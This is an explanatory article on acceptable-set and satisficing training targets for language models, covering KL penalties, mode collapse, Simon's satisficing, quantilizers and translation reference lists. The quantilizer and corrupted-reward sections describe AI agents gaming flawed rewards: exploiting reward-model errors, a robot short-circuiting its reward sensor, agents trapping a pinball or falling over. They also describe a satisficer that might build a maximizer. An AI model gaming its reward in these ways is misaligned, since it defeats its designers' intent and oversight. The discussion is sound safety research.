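# Acceptable-set and satisficing targets for language model responses

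## Two questions: which responses are good enough, and how to choose among them

Many requests to a language model, such as for a poem about rain, a name for a cat, a proof of a theorem or an English translation of a French sentence, have many good answers and no single best one. An acceptable-set target is one proposal for handling such requests. The model's trainers decide which responses are good enough and have the model draw widely from all of them, rather than pushing it towards whichever response scores highest. The idea is related to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for taking an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one.

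Anyone who sets such a target must decide which responses are good enough and how often the model should give each of them. Common training methods settle which responses are good enough, but the frequencies are mostly unplanned.

### How training changes a model's responses

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Given a request, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The same request can therefore produce different answers. Suppose that a model asked to "Suggest a name for my bakery" answers "Golden Loaf" with probability 0.30, "Morning Crumb" with 0.15 and "Rye and Shine" with 0.05. The other 0.50 goes to names no baker could use, such as the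 name of the shop next door.

The model gets its first probabilities from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Lambert divides the post-training that follows into instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference fine-tuning, which uses human judgements of which answer is better; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks where a program can check the result. In reinforcement learning, the model writes some responses, each one receives a score, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely and the rest less likely. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard methods score each response by itself, without considering the mix of responses the model gives over many tries.

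The score often comes from a reward model, a second network that turns a response into a number. People look at pairs of responses and pick the better one, and the reward model is trained to give scores that predict their picks. The prediction usually depends only on the gap between the two scores. If "Golden Loaf" has 2.0 and "Morning Crumb" has 1.0, the predicted chance that a person picks "Golden Loaf" is about 73%. Adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scores have no natural threshold for "good enough", and somebody has to pick one.

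A verifier is a cruder tool, a program or model that marks each response as pass or fail. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests as examples. A verifier could be a script that runs the code a model has written and returns 1 if every test passes, or one that rejects any bakery name already in the business register.

Chasing a score too hard can go wrong. If training maximizes a learned reward and nothing else, the model may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Train against a reward model that happens to overrate exclamation marks, and the language model will end up proposing "Loaf!!!". The usual remedy is a penalty for straying from the reference model, a saved copy of the language model as it stood before the training step. The trainer then maximizes

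expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one distribution P is from another distribution Q, by averaging log(P/Q) over responses drawn from P. The order matters. Suppose training left the bakery model answering "Golden Loaf" every time. With the new model first, as in the formula, the divergence is log(1/0.30), or about 1.2. Swap the two and it is infinite, because the new model gives probability zero to names that the reference model still produces.

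Most systems that learn from human preferences use this KL penalty. With it, the exact optimum is the reference model reweighted by an exponential of the reward. But the open model family Olmo 3 had no KL penalty in its final reinforcement learning stage, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which traced the models through training.

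### The acceptable set, and what a pass/fail test leaves open

The acceptable set A(x) is the set of all responses to a request x that count as good enough. The boundary is the test that determines whether a response is in A(x), such as a verifier, a reward-model score above some threshold, or the baker's own opinion. The sampling rule gives the probability that a system picks each response in A(x).

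A model's behaviour on a request then comes apart into two pieces. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, write Z(x) for the total probability that the model places on acceptable responses. If π(y|x) is the probability of one acceptable response y, then its share of that total is

q(y|x) = π(y|x) / Z(x).

For the bakery model, Z is 0.50. A model that gives unusable names less often has a higher Z. The three usable names have shares q of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which are the model's rule for sampling among them.

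When a request has only one correct answer, the second question doesn't arise. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives the example of Albert Einstein's birthday. A request for a bakery name can have many good answers. Suppose the baker would be happy with any of a hundred names, and a verifier passes exactly those hundred. One model always answers "Golden Loaf", while another gives each of the hundred names equally often. Both always pass, so both earn an average reward of 1, the highest possible.

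The same thing happens with any pass/fail test. The average reward on a request is Z(x), and Lochab and colleagues prove that every distribution that stays inside the acceptable set reaches the maximum, however unevenly it divides probability among the acceptable responses. Once a model has reached one of these distributions, the reward doesn't push it towards any other. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the objective as completely flat over all of them.

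Finer scores do not solve the problem. If one name scores 2.00 and the next best scores 1.99, the single best solution without a KL penalty is to give the first name every time, even though no customer would notice the difference. If several names tie for the top score, any split of probability among them is equally good. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that moving all the probability onto one of several equally rewarded responses is still optimal. A KL penalty helps because it makes the best solution depend on the reference model's probabilities as well as the scores. How much it helps depends on β, and with a small β most of the probability can still go to the top-scoring names.

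Training with a flat objective still changes how probability is shared among the correct responses, because training works from samples. A response that happens to come up more often in one batch is reinforced more, so it comes up more often in the next. Lochab and colleagues showed this in a toy setting with three correct outputs, where they could track the exact probabilities. Even when the three outputs started out equally likely, training concentrated the probability on an arbitrary one of them.

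Kulkarni and colleagues saw the same kind of drift in a real model. They first prepared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve mathematics problems in five languages in roughly equal measure. They then trained it with a reward that depended only on correctness, not on language. The model concentrated on Chinese for a set of grade-school problems and on Spanish for a set of competition problems. Its accuracy differs between languages, which may explain some of the drift.

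The extreme form of this is called mode collapse, in which a model's probability concentrates on a few of the responses it could give. It is easy to confuse with ordinary improvement, since a model that stops giving bad answers also becomes less varied. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two by measuring variety only among successful responses. It uses the effective number of distinct valid answers, which is the exponential of the entropy of their shares. For the bakery model, shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 give an effective number of about 2.5. Three equal shares would give 3, and "Golden Loaf" every time would give 1. If training moves the half of the probability that was on unusable names onto the three usable ones without changing their shares, the number stays at about 2.5 and the model has improved without collapsing, whereas a fall towards 1 means it has collapsed.

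How much of the variety lost in training is collapse in this stricter sense depends heavily on the task. Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety among all of a model's answers with the variety among its correct answers, on tasks with a checkable result. On one programming benchmark, less than 10% of the loss was narrowing among correct answers, and the rest was the disappearance of wrong ones. On a benchmark of instructions with checkable formats, 83% was narrowing among correct answers. A report that a model has become "less diverse" could therefore mean that it gives fewer wrong answers or that its correct answers vary less.

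### Four sampling rules

If the reward will not choose the shares, a designer can. Four rules turn up repeatedly.

The designer can keep the model's own proportions by removing the unusable bakery names and scaling up the probabilities of the rest, so that "Golden Loaf" still comes up twice as often as "Morning Crumb". Dymetman calls the result the filtered model, meaning the reference model restricted to acceptable responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Alternatively, the designer can give every acceptable name the same probability, here one third, which is the target that Lochab and colleagues train towards.

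Training can also favour unusual responses. "Rye and Shine" is good enough and the model seldom gives it, so training raises its probability. Lanchantin and colleagues take the responses above a quality threshold and pick the one least like the others.

Finally, the system can return several responses and let the baker choose. This changes what the user receives as well as the probabilities behind it. *Forty Shades of Blue* trains one model to answer the same request under several numbered roles, and rewards each role for differing from the rest. The responses can go straight to the user, or to another model that ranks them or merges them into a single answer.

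### Breadth and quality

Breadth is how much of the acceptable set a model actually produces. Measuring it requires repeated requests, whereas quality can be judged from a single response. Inspecting one bakery name, for example, won't reveal that every other baker got the same one. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same point about mode collapse in general, noting that a metric that grades outputs one at a time can't detect the collapse because the collapsed outputs are good. Lanchantin and colleagues note that a model can often maximize standard scores, such as accuracy or win rate against another model, while giving the same response to a prompt every time.

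Real models behave somewhat like the first bakery model. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, across all the strategies they compared. Without any countermeasure, two characters drawn at random from a model's output shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, and names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. When Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for a random persona, the persona was named Astrid more than one time in ten.

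The pattern also appears when models name brands. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) asked 102 models to name one brand in each of 42 categories, such as running shoes, and found that 89% of a model's answers matched its own most common answer. This may not hurt a shopper who asks once, but it might hurt the makers of other brands.

Quality can also rise while breadth falls. In the Olmo 3 family, Karouzos and colleagues found that the fully trained models beat the original pretrained one in more than 97% of creative writing comparisons, as judged by another language model. But the effective number of different stories in a batch of sixteen fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 over the same training.

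Whether breadth matters depends on the use. A baker who asks once wants one good name and has no use for others. A bank that answers customers' questions may want the same answer every time. Breadth does matter to a novelist looking for ideas or a scientist looking for hypotheses, who will read many responses and keep one or two. It also matters to people who generate training data with a model, because the next model learns whatever the first one repeats.

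Variety also matters for hard problems with a definite answer, where a common tactic is to sample many attempts. One measure of success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses passes. Another approach is a majority vote, which takes the most frequent answer. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that were each right about 49% of the time on algebra problems. With a majority vote over sixteen samples, the model with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15%, and the other gained 7%.

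Some of the people affected never send a request. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe the loss of variety in creative writing as a social dilemma, in which each user benefits but the overall range of writing narrows. The stakes are higher when the request concerns a contested question. On a set of prompts about values and controversial topics, one branch of the Olmo 3 family lost 78% of the original model's variety after training, among the steepest falls in the study. The measurements could show that the answers had become more alike, but not whose views had disappeared.

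## Satisficing theory and quantilizers

The idea of a good-enough option comes from the study of human decisions. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that a rational person knows the options, can put a value on every outcome and works out which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people do, or even can do, such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a less demanding model in which people choose a good-enough option, and in a 1956 sequel he introduced the word "satisfice" for this.

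### Simon's model

Simon's model replaces the usual scale of payoffs with two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. His main example is a person selling a house who regards any price over $15,000 as satisfactory. That figure is the seller's aspiration level, the standard an option must meet before the seller accepts it, and it marks the boundary of the acceptable set.

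When an action may have several outcomes, the decision maker works out which outcomes would be satisfactory and then looks for an action that can lead only to those. Simon tried this on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best one, he reduced the number he had to examine to fewer than 100.

Options often turn up one at a time, and the decision maker takes the first satisfactory one. In the house sale, the order depends on when buyers appear. In chess, it depends on the player, who usually plays the first forced checkmate they find. Simon admitted that he could not predict which checkmate a player would find first, because he had no theory of the order in which people examine their options. The search order therefore determines which satisfactory option is chosen, as a sampling rule would, and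 the model leaves it mostly unspecified.

The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Simon also worked out that a fully informed seller would set each day's lowest acceptable price equal to what they can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the third day. The third offer averages $15,000, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above $15,000. That policy yields $16,250 on average, which becomes the lowest acceptable price for the first day.

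Few sellers know the distribution of offers, so Simon expected them to start high, watch the offers and adjust. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes how research on rules of this kind has since spread through economics, psychology and management. Artinger and Gigerenzer studied 628 used-car dealers and found that 97% satisficed in some form. Most started near the middle of the price range for comparable cars and cut the price by about 3% if the car had not sold after 24 days.

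Simon's 1956 paper examined the environment in which a search takes place, using a model of an animal looking for food. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of that model, shows how much it helps to see ahead and move fairly directly when resources are rare, so two searchers with the same standard can get very different results.

In Simon's theory, the aspiration level rises when good options are plentiful, until few of them meet it. He wanted this adjustment to leave a nearly unique answer. A model trained this way would lose most of a hundred good bakery names because there were so many, so a trainer who wants a wide range of answers has to keep the standard fixed.

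Simon also allowed several standards at once. A person comparing jobs may set separate minimums for salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, without deciding how much of one is worth giving up for another. SITAlign, a recent method for language models, likewise sets minimum scores on some criteria.

### Is satisficing just maximizing a yes/no function?

One can redescribe any satisficer as a maximizer by giving every acceptable option the value 1 and every other option 0, so that the highest-valued options are exactly the acceptable ones. On this view, satisficing and optimizing differ only in wording. Jan Odhnoff, writing about business economics in 1965, saw room for both kinds of model but advised against general use of the words "satisficing" and "optimizing", because people took them to describe the quality of a choice. An optimal result can still be unsatisfactory, as when the best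 offer for the house is $9,000 and the seller considers that too low.

A satisficer can be correctly described as maximizing a function with only two values, but that description doesn't explain how it chooses among acceptable options. Such a function usually has many maximizers. As with pass/fail rewards, something outside the function, such as the order of search or an accident of training, has to determine which one the satisficer chooses.

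The redescription does expose the danger that a modest goal can lead to extreme behaviour when success is uncertain. Suppose a trading program must earn at least $1,000. If it maximizes the probability of reaching that sum, it again has a graded quantity to increase, and it may take drastic steps to raise the probability from 99% to 99.9%.

### Picking and choosing

In their 1977 essay "Picking and Choosing", the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. People choose when they have a reason to prefer one option to the others, and pick when they take one without such a reason, as a shopper does with identical tins of soup.

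The traditional example is Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. In *How to think about satisficing*, the philosopher Chris Tucker (2016) considers a version with people, in which only total well-being matters and you can give 50 units of it to either Joe or Jack. The gain of 50 units justifies helping Joe instead of Jack, and it equally justifies helping Jack instead of Joe. You have a good reason for either choice, but no reason to prefer one to the other.

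Picking between equally good options need not be random. Most shoppers probably take the nearest tin of soup, which is harmless. But if a language model has a similar habit and a million bakers ask it for a name, its picks together have consequences that no single pick has. Even if there is no reason to give a particular baker "Rye and Shine" instead of "Golden Loaf", there may be a good reason not to give everyone "Golden Loaf". Picking applies only to ties, though, and an acceptable set will usually also contain options that differ in quality, where it is harder to justify choosing a worse one.

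### Taking less when better is known

Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller would prefer an offer of $25,000 to one of $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. He replied that the seller may not have both offers at once, and that a yes/no payoff may be a fair approximation if extra money quickly loses its value to the seller. Neither reply applies to a seller who has both offers and wants the extra $9,000.

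Philosophers have argued about a pure form of this case, in which a person knows all the options and how they rank. Tucker describes two people who might take less than the best. Mary wants as much of a good as she can get, but she might take less because of something else she cares about, such as not violating someone's rights. Suzy might take less because she wants only enough, and the lesser option gives her that. Tucker counts only Suzy as a true satisficer, and he finds that nearly all published defences of satisficing defend choices like Mary's.

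The main argument against Suzy has two premises. The first is that a better option always gives you some reason to take it. The second is that if you have a reason to take an option, only a competing consideration can make it appropriate to take another. Suzy has no competing consideration, so on this argument she chooses wrongly. Tucker accepts the first premise but rejects the second, suggesting that some reasons justify an act without requiring it. On his view, the chance of a better life both justifies and requires taking it while your life is going badly, but only justifies taking it once you are flourishing. Someone offered a life with 9,000,000 units of well-being or one with 9,000,001 may therefore take either.

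Ben Bradley, another philosopher, had objected that satisficers turn down the best option for no reason. Tucker replies that an option's 9,000,000 units of well-being are a very strong reason to take it, and therefore to leave the others. Critics also say it is incoherent to aim at something and then settle for less of it. That would be a fair objection to someone who aims to get the most, but Suzy aims to get at least 9,000,000 units, and her choice achieves that.

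These replies show that Suzy's position is consistent, but they give others little reason to share it. Tucker calls the outcome a kind of stalemate and leaves a positive argument for later. The choice in his example is also much easier to defend than turning down a free $9,000, because the loss is only one part in nine million.

A trainer who wants an acceptable set could try to avoid siding with Suzy by denying that the better response is known. Suppose a reward model scores two bakery names at 2.00 and 1.99. The usual formula for turning scores into predicted preferences gives a 50.25% chance that a person prefers the first name, so the ranking is nearly worthless. Even so, if both scores are equally noisy, the first name is still a slightly better bet. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that whoever selects the highest of many noisy scores should expect the result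 to be worse than its score, and that correcting the estimates for noise removes this disappointment without necessarily improving the selection. With scores this close and noisy, giving the second name is almost as good a bet as giving the first, but the noise isn't a reason to give it.

Competing considerations do give a trainer a reason to accept a slightly worse response. A novelist wants names that differ from one another, and readers may not want the same name, such as Elara, in every novel. A trainer who gives up a little quality for variety is in Mary's position, and almost no one in the dispute thinks Mary is always wrong. But this defence doesn't justify giving a clearly worse response when variety helps nobody.

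### Quantilizers

The score may also be least reliable at the top, which is another reason to stop short of it. The computer scientist Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer for this problem while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, gives the example of an AI system told to make money on the stock market. If its utility function, the score it tries to raise, leaves out market crashes, a system that maximizes it has no reason to avoid causing one.

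A quantilizer needs a utility function and a base distribution, which gives each action's default probability and might describe what a human would do. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities.

The bakery model can serve as a base distribution, with probabilities of 0.30 for "Golden Loaf", 0.15 for "Morning Crumb" and 0.05 for "Rye and Shine". Suppose the utility function ranks "Rye and Shine" highest, then "Golden Loaf", then "Morning Crumb". With q = 0.2, the top fifth of the probability consists of all 0.05 for "Rye and Shine" and 0.15 of the 0.30 for "Golden Loaf". Dividing both by 0.2 gives the new probabilities, 0.25 for "Rye and Shine" and 0.75 for "Golden Loaf". With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the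 base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that can only take actions with nonzero probability in the base distribution.

No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. "Rye and Shine" hits that limit, going from 0.05 to 0.25. If D(a) is the base probability of an action and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all actions. Replacing each Q(a) by the larger D(a)/q gives

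expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

If the base distribution causes some disaster 1 time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes it at most 1 time in 1,000. With q = 0.01 the limit rises to 1 in 100, and with q = 0.0001 the quantilizer could cause the disaster every time.

This limit on cost holds even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous or has written the cost down. It allows for the worst case, in which every disastrous action has high enough utility to be kept. The cost must be non-negative, however. If half the base distribution's actions do a unit of harm and half do a unit of good, the average cost is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit cost in this way.

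The bound applies to a single draw, so a language model would have to quantilize whole responses for it to hold. If the model instead kept the top tenth at every token, a two-token response could become 100 times as likely, and a ten-token response ten billion times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

MIRI also argues that quantilizers avoid a problem with plain satisficers, which might build a maximizer because doing so is often an excellent way to reach a threshold. A quantilizer will rarely build one if that action is rare in the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant are less reassured, because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds other agents.

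### A fixed threshold instead of a fixed fraction

An acceptable set normally has a fixed standard of quality, and the fraction of responses that meet it varies from request to request. The filtered model makes each acceptable response 1/Z times as likely, where Z is again the total probability of acceptable responses. Filtering can therefore multiply the expected hidden harm by at most 1/Z, instead of 1/q. For the bakery, where Z is 0.5, a hidden failure can become at most twice as likely. On a hard request where only one response in a thousand passes, it can become up to a thousand times as likely, until its probability reaches 1.

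A fixed fraction has the opposite weakness, since it caps the risk but lets quality vary. Even if the score always ranks acceptable responses above the others, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives an acceptable response only 1% of the time when Z is 0.001. On an easy request it is needlessly strict, as when it dropped "Morning Crumb", a name the baker could have used.

Simon's sequential search suggests a compromise in which the system draws responses from the reference model one at a time and returns the first acceptable one. With no limit on the number of draws, this gives exactly the filtered model. If the system instead gives up after n draws and returns a harmless apology, no other response can be more than n times as likely as it was in the reference model. A limit of ten draws therefore gives the same tenfold bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and every response except the apology has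 passed the test. However, with this limit the system returns the apology about one time in a thousand when Z is 0.5, and 99% of the time when Z is 0.001.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied a fixed threshold without a base distribution. They considered agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations, such as a house robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Their agent explores every state, chooses uniformly at random among those with an observed reward of at least δ, then goes to the chosen state and stays there.

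Suppose there are 1,000 states with rewards between 0 and 1, and at most one has a false reading. Suppose too that for any threshold δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states reach it. With δ = 0.968, at least 32 states qualify, so an agent that picks among them at random has no more than a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the false one. The others have true rewards of at least 0.968. The agent therefore earns at least about 0.94 on average, while an agent that chose the highest reading might earn nothing. A higher threshold would raise the minimum reward of the correctly read states but could leave fewer of them, making the false one more likely to be picked.

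Everitt and colleagues also tried this in a small simulated grid, with one tile that appeared to give a reward of 1 but really gave 0, and up to four goal tiles that gave 0.9. With four goal tiles, a standard learning agent earned a true reward of about 0.01 per step, while the random-picking agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, close to the 0.72 expected from picking evenly among the five tiles. With one goal tile, picking evenly would give 0.45, but the random-picking agents earned between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold. The same two tiles meet every threshold tested, so the shortfall presumably comes from how the agents learned rather than from the rule.

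Sampling evenly from a set of options is safe only if few of them are bad. Everitt and colleagues warn against sampling evenly among high-reward plans, because many of those plans may reach the same false reward in different ways. Text has a similar problem, since a single wrong answer that the verifier accepts can be worded in many ways.

### A test on flawed rewards

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers against agents that exploit a flawed reward. Each of its three simulated tasks had a true reward and a proxy, an imperfect substitute that the agent received instead. In a driving task, the proxy was distance to the right, and the maximizing agent parked on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In a walking task, the proxy was forward lean, and the agent leaned forward and fell over. In video pinball, the proxy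 was the game score, and the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever.

Each quantilizer was a network trained to imitate the top fraction q of recorded human attempts, ranked by proxy reward. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizing agent on all three tasks, but they did not consistently beat imitation of all the recordings. At walking, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, while larger fractions gave no substantial gain. At driving and pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

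The pinball result is awkward because pinball was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only a sample of human play, so they could only approximate the distribution they were meant to follow. He had just 380 recorded pinball games, and the top 1% of those is about four games.

His theoretical results further limit when the method is useful. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the proxy may badly overrate an action but can underrate it only by a limited amount. If the overrating is limited instead, either pure imitation or pure maximization has a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. On this evidence, quantilizing is much safer than maximizing a bad score, but it may not be worth using if imitation already works well enough.

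### Choosing q and the base distribution

Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trustworthy base distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its average error or choose an acceptable risk. They also worry that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without much warning.

The reference model is an obvious choice of base distribution for a language model, but it may not deserve trust. To promise at most 1 failure in 1,000 with q = 0.1, a developer must know that the reference model fails at most 1 time in 10,000. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 sampled responses with no failures, and someone must be able to recognize a failure in any of them. This check is most likely to miss the hidden harms that quantilizers are meant to limit.

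The base distribution also limits breadth. A quantilizer can make a rare response more common, by a factor of up to 1/q, but it can't produce a response that has zero probability under the reference model. It also doesn't even out the probabilities of the responses it keeps. If the reference model names most of its heroines Elara and the utility function doesn't penalize the name, the quantilizer will name most of them Elara too.

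## Translation: writing down every acceptable answer

The most literal way to set the boundary is to have people write down every acceptable answer. Translation researchers tried this on a large scale in the 2010s because they had trouble grading machine translations.

Translations were usually scored with BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with one or more human translations, called references. A correct translation that uses different words gets a low score. *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations* (Bojar, Macháček and colleagues, 2013) cites a finding that about a third of the words in a system's output contained no errors but had no match in the reference.

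### Networks of interchangeable phrases

In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) argued that the formulas behind such scores were sound but the reference sets were too small. They built a tool that let annotators type short interchangeable phrases and combine them into longer ones.

One of their examples is the Spanish phrase for "the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi". The annotator lists five names for the office: "prime minister", "prime-minister", "premier", "PM" and "head of government". Each fits into "the Italian ___" or "the ___ of Italy", which makes 5 × 2 = 10 descriptions. He can be called "Silvio Berlusconi" or "Berlusconi". The name can come first, followed by a comma and the description, or the description can come first, with or without a comma. That makes 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 phrases from 13 short entries.

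A full sentence with eight options in each of ten places would have 8¹⁰ translations, or about 1.07 billion. Dreyer and Marcu's annotators covered 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words, and spent two to two and a half hours on each. The most productive annotators were English speakers who could look at four existing translations. Their networks typically contained about 590 million translations for an Arabic sentence and 7.8 billion for a Chinese one.

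HyTER, the score built on these networks, is the smallest number of word changes needed to turn a new translation into one in the network, divided by the number of words in that match. "The Italian premier Silvio Berlusconi" is in the network, so it scores 0, the best possible. "Italian premier Silvio Berlusconi" needs one change, adding "the", to match that five-word phrase, so it scores 1/5, or 0.2.

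Machine translations were on average almost twice as far from the networks as human translations, a wider gap than BLEU or the other automatic scores showed. On single sentences in Chinese, HyTER correlated at 0.71 with how much a human editor had corrected, compared with 0.61 for BLEU with four references. For Arabic, BLEU did slightly better, at 0.68 compared with 0.64 for HyTER.

HyTER sets a boundary around the acceptable translations but gives no rule for sampling among them, since every translation in the network scores 0. These translations form an equivalence class, a group of responses that differ in wording but count as the same answer. Later work on open-ended requests trains a classifier to group responses this way.

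### How complete were the lists?

A complete network would contain any correct translation someone else produced. Dreyer and Marcu compared the networks with independent human translations, which were still 19% away from the networks for Arabic and 34% away for Chinese. Adding a third annotator's work changed these distances by no more than 1%, so more annotators of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

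About half of the missing matches came from small differences, such as an optional "the", "this" in place of "that", or a different spelling of a name. These barely change a score based on distance, but a pass/fail test against the list would reject a good translation for one missing "the", as in the newspaper-style "Italian premier Silvio Berlusconi".

The networks also contain some bad sentences. Three English speakers judged the listed translations that were closest to real human and machine output. For 4% of these, all three gave a rating below "grammatical but slightly odd".

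Bojar and colleagues measured agreement between annotators more directly, in Czech. Their translators produced *Many Czech References for 50 Sentences Selected from WMT11 Data* (2013), a collection of 15.4 million translations, or about 300,000 per sentence. Two translators worked separately on 25 of the sentences, and on average only 4.4% of their combined translations appeared on both lists.

This looks like more disagreement than it is, because small differences multiply across a sentence. Suppose two translators each offer three options at six places in a sentence, and two of the three match at every place. Each list has 3⁶ = 729 translations, but the lists share only 2⁶ = 64, which is 4.6% of the 1,394 different translations in total. A test that used one translator's list would therefore reject most of the other's translations.

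Merging the translators' options before multiplying produces more translations. The two translators have four different options between them at each of the six places, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 translations instead of 1,394. When Dreyer and Marcu merged all their annotators' Chinese networks phrase by phrase, the median rose from 26 billion translations to 850 billion.

Merging like this works only if a choice in one place doesn't restrict the choices elsewhere, but in Czech it often does. For example, two Czech terms for "city council" differ in grammatical gender, and the verb has to agree with whichever term is used. Bojar and colleagues therefore had translators attach conditions to their phrases.

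HyTER didn't spread to new texts because annotating them by hand took too much work. Apidianaki, Wisniewski and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Paraphrase Lattice Creation for HyTER Machine Translation Evaluation*, built the networks automatically from a database of paraphrases. On Dreyer and Marcu's sentences, the automatic version worked about as well as hand annotation for Arabic and somewhat worse for Chinese. On a larger and newer collection, it ranked between sixth and tenth of 15 scores, depending on the language. Some of its substitutions were also loose. It turned "Matt Damon downplays diversity in filmmaking" into "Matt Damon underestimates richness in cinematography", which is a different claim.

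### Duolingo's weighted lists

Duolingo, a language-learning company, keeps lists of acceptable translations to mark learners' answers when its app asks them to translate short sentences. Trained translators write the first version of each list, and the company adds users' answers once it has verified them. In 2020 it released lists for five languages and held a competition called STAPLE, which Mayhew, Bicknell and colleagues (2020) describe in *Simultaneous Translation and Paraphrase for Language Education*. Given an English sentence, a system had to produce as many of the listed translations as it could.

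The website for Duolingo's *STAPLE* competition (2020) gives the example "is my explanation clear?", which has 16 accepted Portuguese translations. They come from four two-way choices: whether to include the article "a" ("the"), which word to use for "explanation", which verb to use for "is", and whether the subject or the verb comes first.

Each translation has a weight based on how often learners gave it. If learners gave a translation c times, its weight is (√c + 1) divided by the sum of (√c + 1) over the whole list, so the weights add up to 1. The four largest here are 0.267, 0.162, 0.111 and 0.088.

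Suppose a system returns those four translations and one wrong one. Its precision, the share of its answers that are on the list, is 4/5 = 0.80. Its weighted recall, the total weight of the listed translations it found, is 0.63. The score F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × weighted recall / (precision + weighted recall) = 0.70.

A system that returned only the most common translation would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.27, for an F1 of 0.42. The final score, weighted macro F1, is the average F1 over all the English sentences, each counted equally.

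The weights define a sampling rule based on learners' answers, and weighted recall is the chance that a translation drawn by that rule is one the system found. The weights are spread more evenly than the learners' answers because they are based on the square root of each translation's frequency. The published weights imply that about 58% of the learners' accepted answers were the most common translation, which has a weight of only 0.27. Using the exponential of the entropy to measure variety, as before, the learners' frequencies are equivalent to about 3.8 equally common translations, and the weights to about 10.7.

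Using human frequencies keeps odd but correct answers rare, which suits an app for learners. But it also preserves people's habits, and frequency is not the same as quality. In the Portuguese example, the machine translation that Duolingo supplied as a high-quality reference was only the third most common answer.

Systems submitted unordered lists, so the competition never tested whether they could reproduce these probabilities. But two teams sampled their training examples in proportion to the weights, and Mayhew and colleagues estimated that using the weights in some form added about 0.075 to a system's F1.

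### Generate many, then filter

A team led from Johns Hopkins University won in all five languages. Khayrallah, Bremerman and colleagues (2020), in *The JHU Submission to the 2020 Duolingo Shared Task*, describe training an ordinary translation model and then training it further on Duolingo's lists, with extra copies of the most common answer. The model generated 1,000 candidates for each English sentence, and the team kept those that scored close enough to the top one. With a cutoff of 0.40 on the logarithmic scale, for example, a candidate had to score at least 67% as high as the top one. Using a score cutoff beat keeping a fixed number of candidates by 2 to 3.3 points out of 100, presumably because some sentences have many more good translations than others.

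The table compares the winning scores with those for a list of the five most common human answers, all of them correct.

| Language | Mean accepted translations per sentence | Median | Winning F1 | F1 of the five most common answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 63 | 36 | 0.555 | 0.643 |
| Japanese | 342 | 192 | 0.318 | 0.231 |
| Korean | 280 | 154 | 0.404 | 0.266 |
| Portuguese | 132 | 68 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
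| Vietnamese | 56 | 30 | 0.558 | 0.692 |

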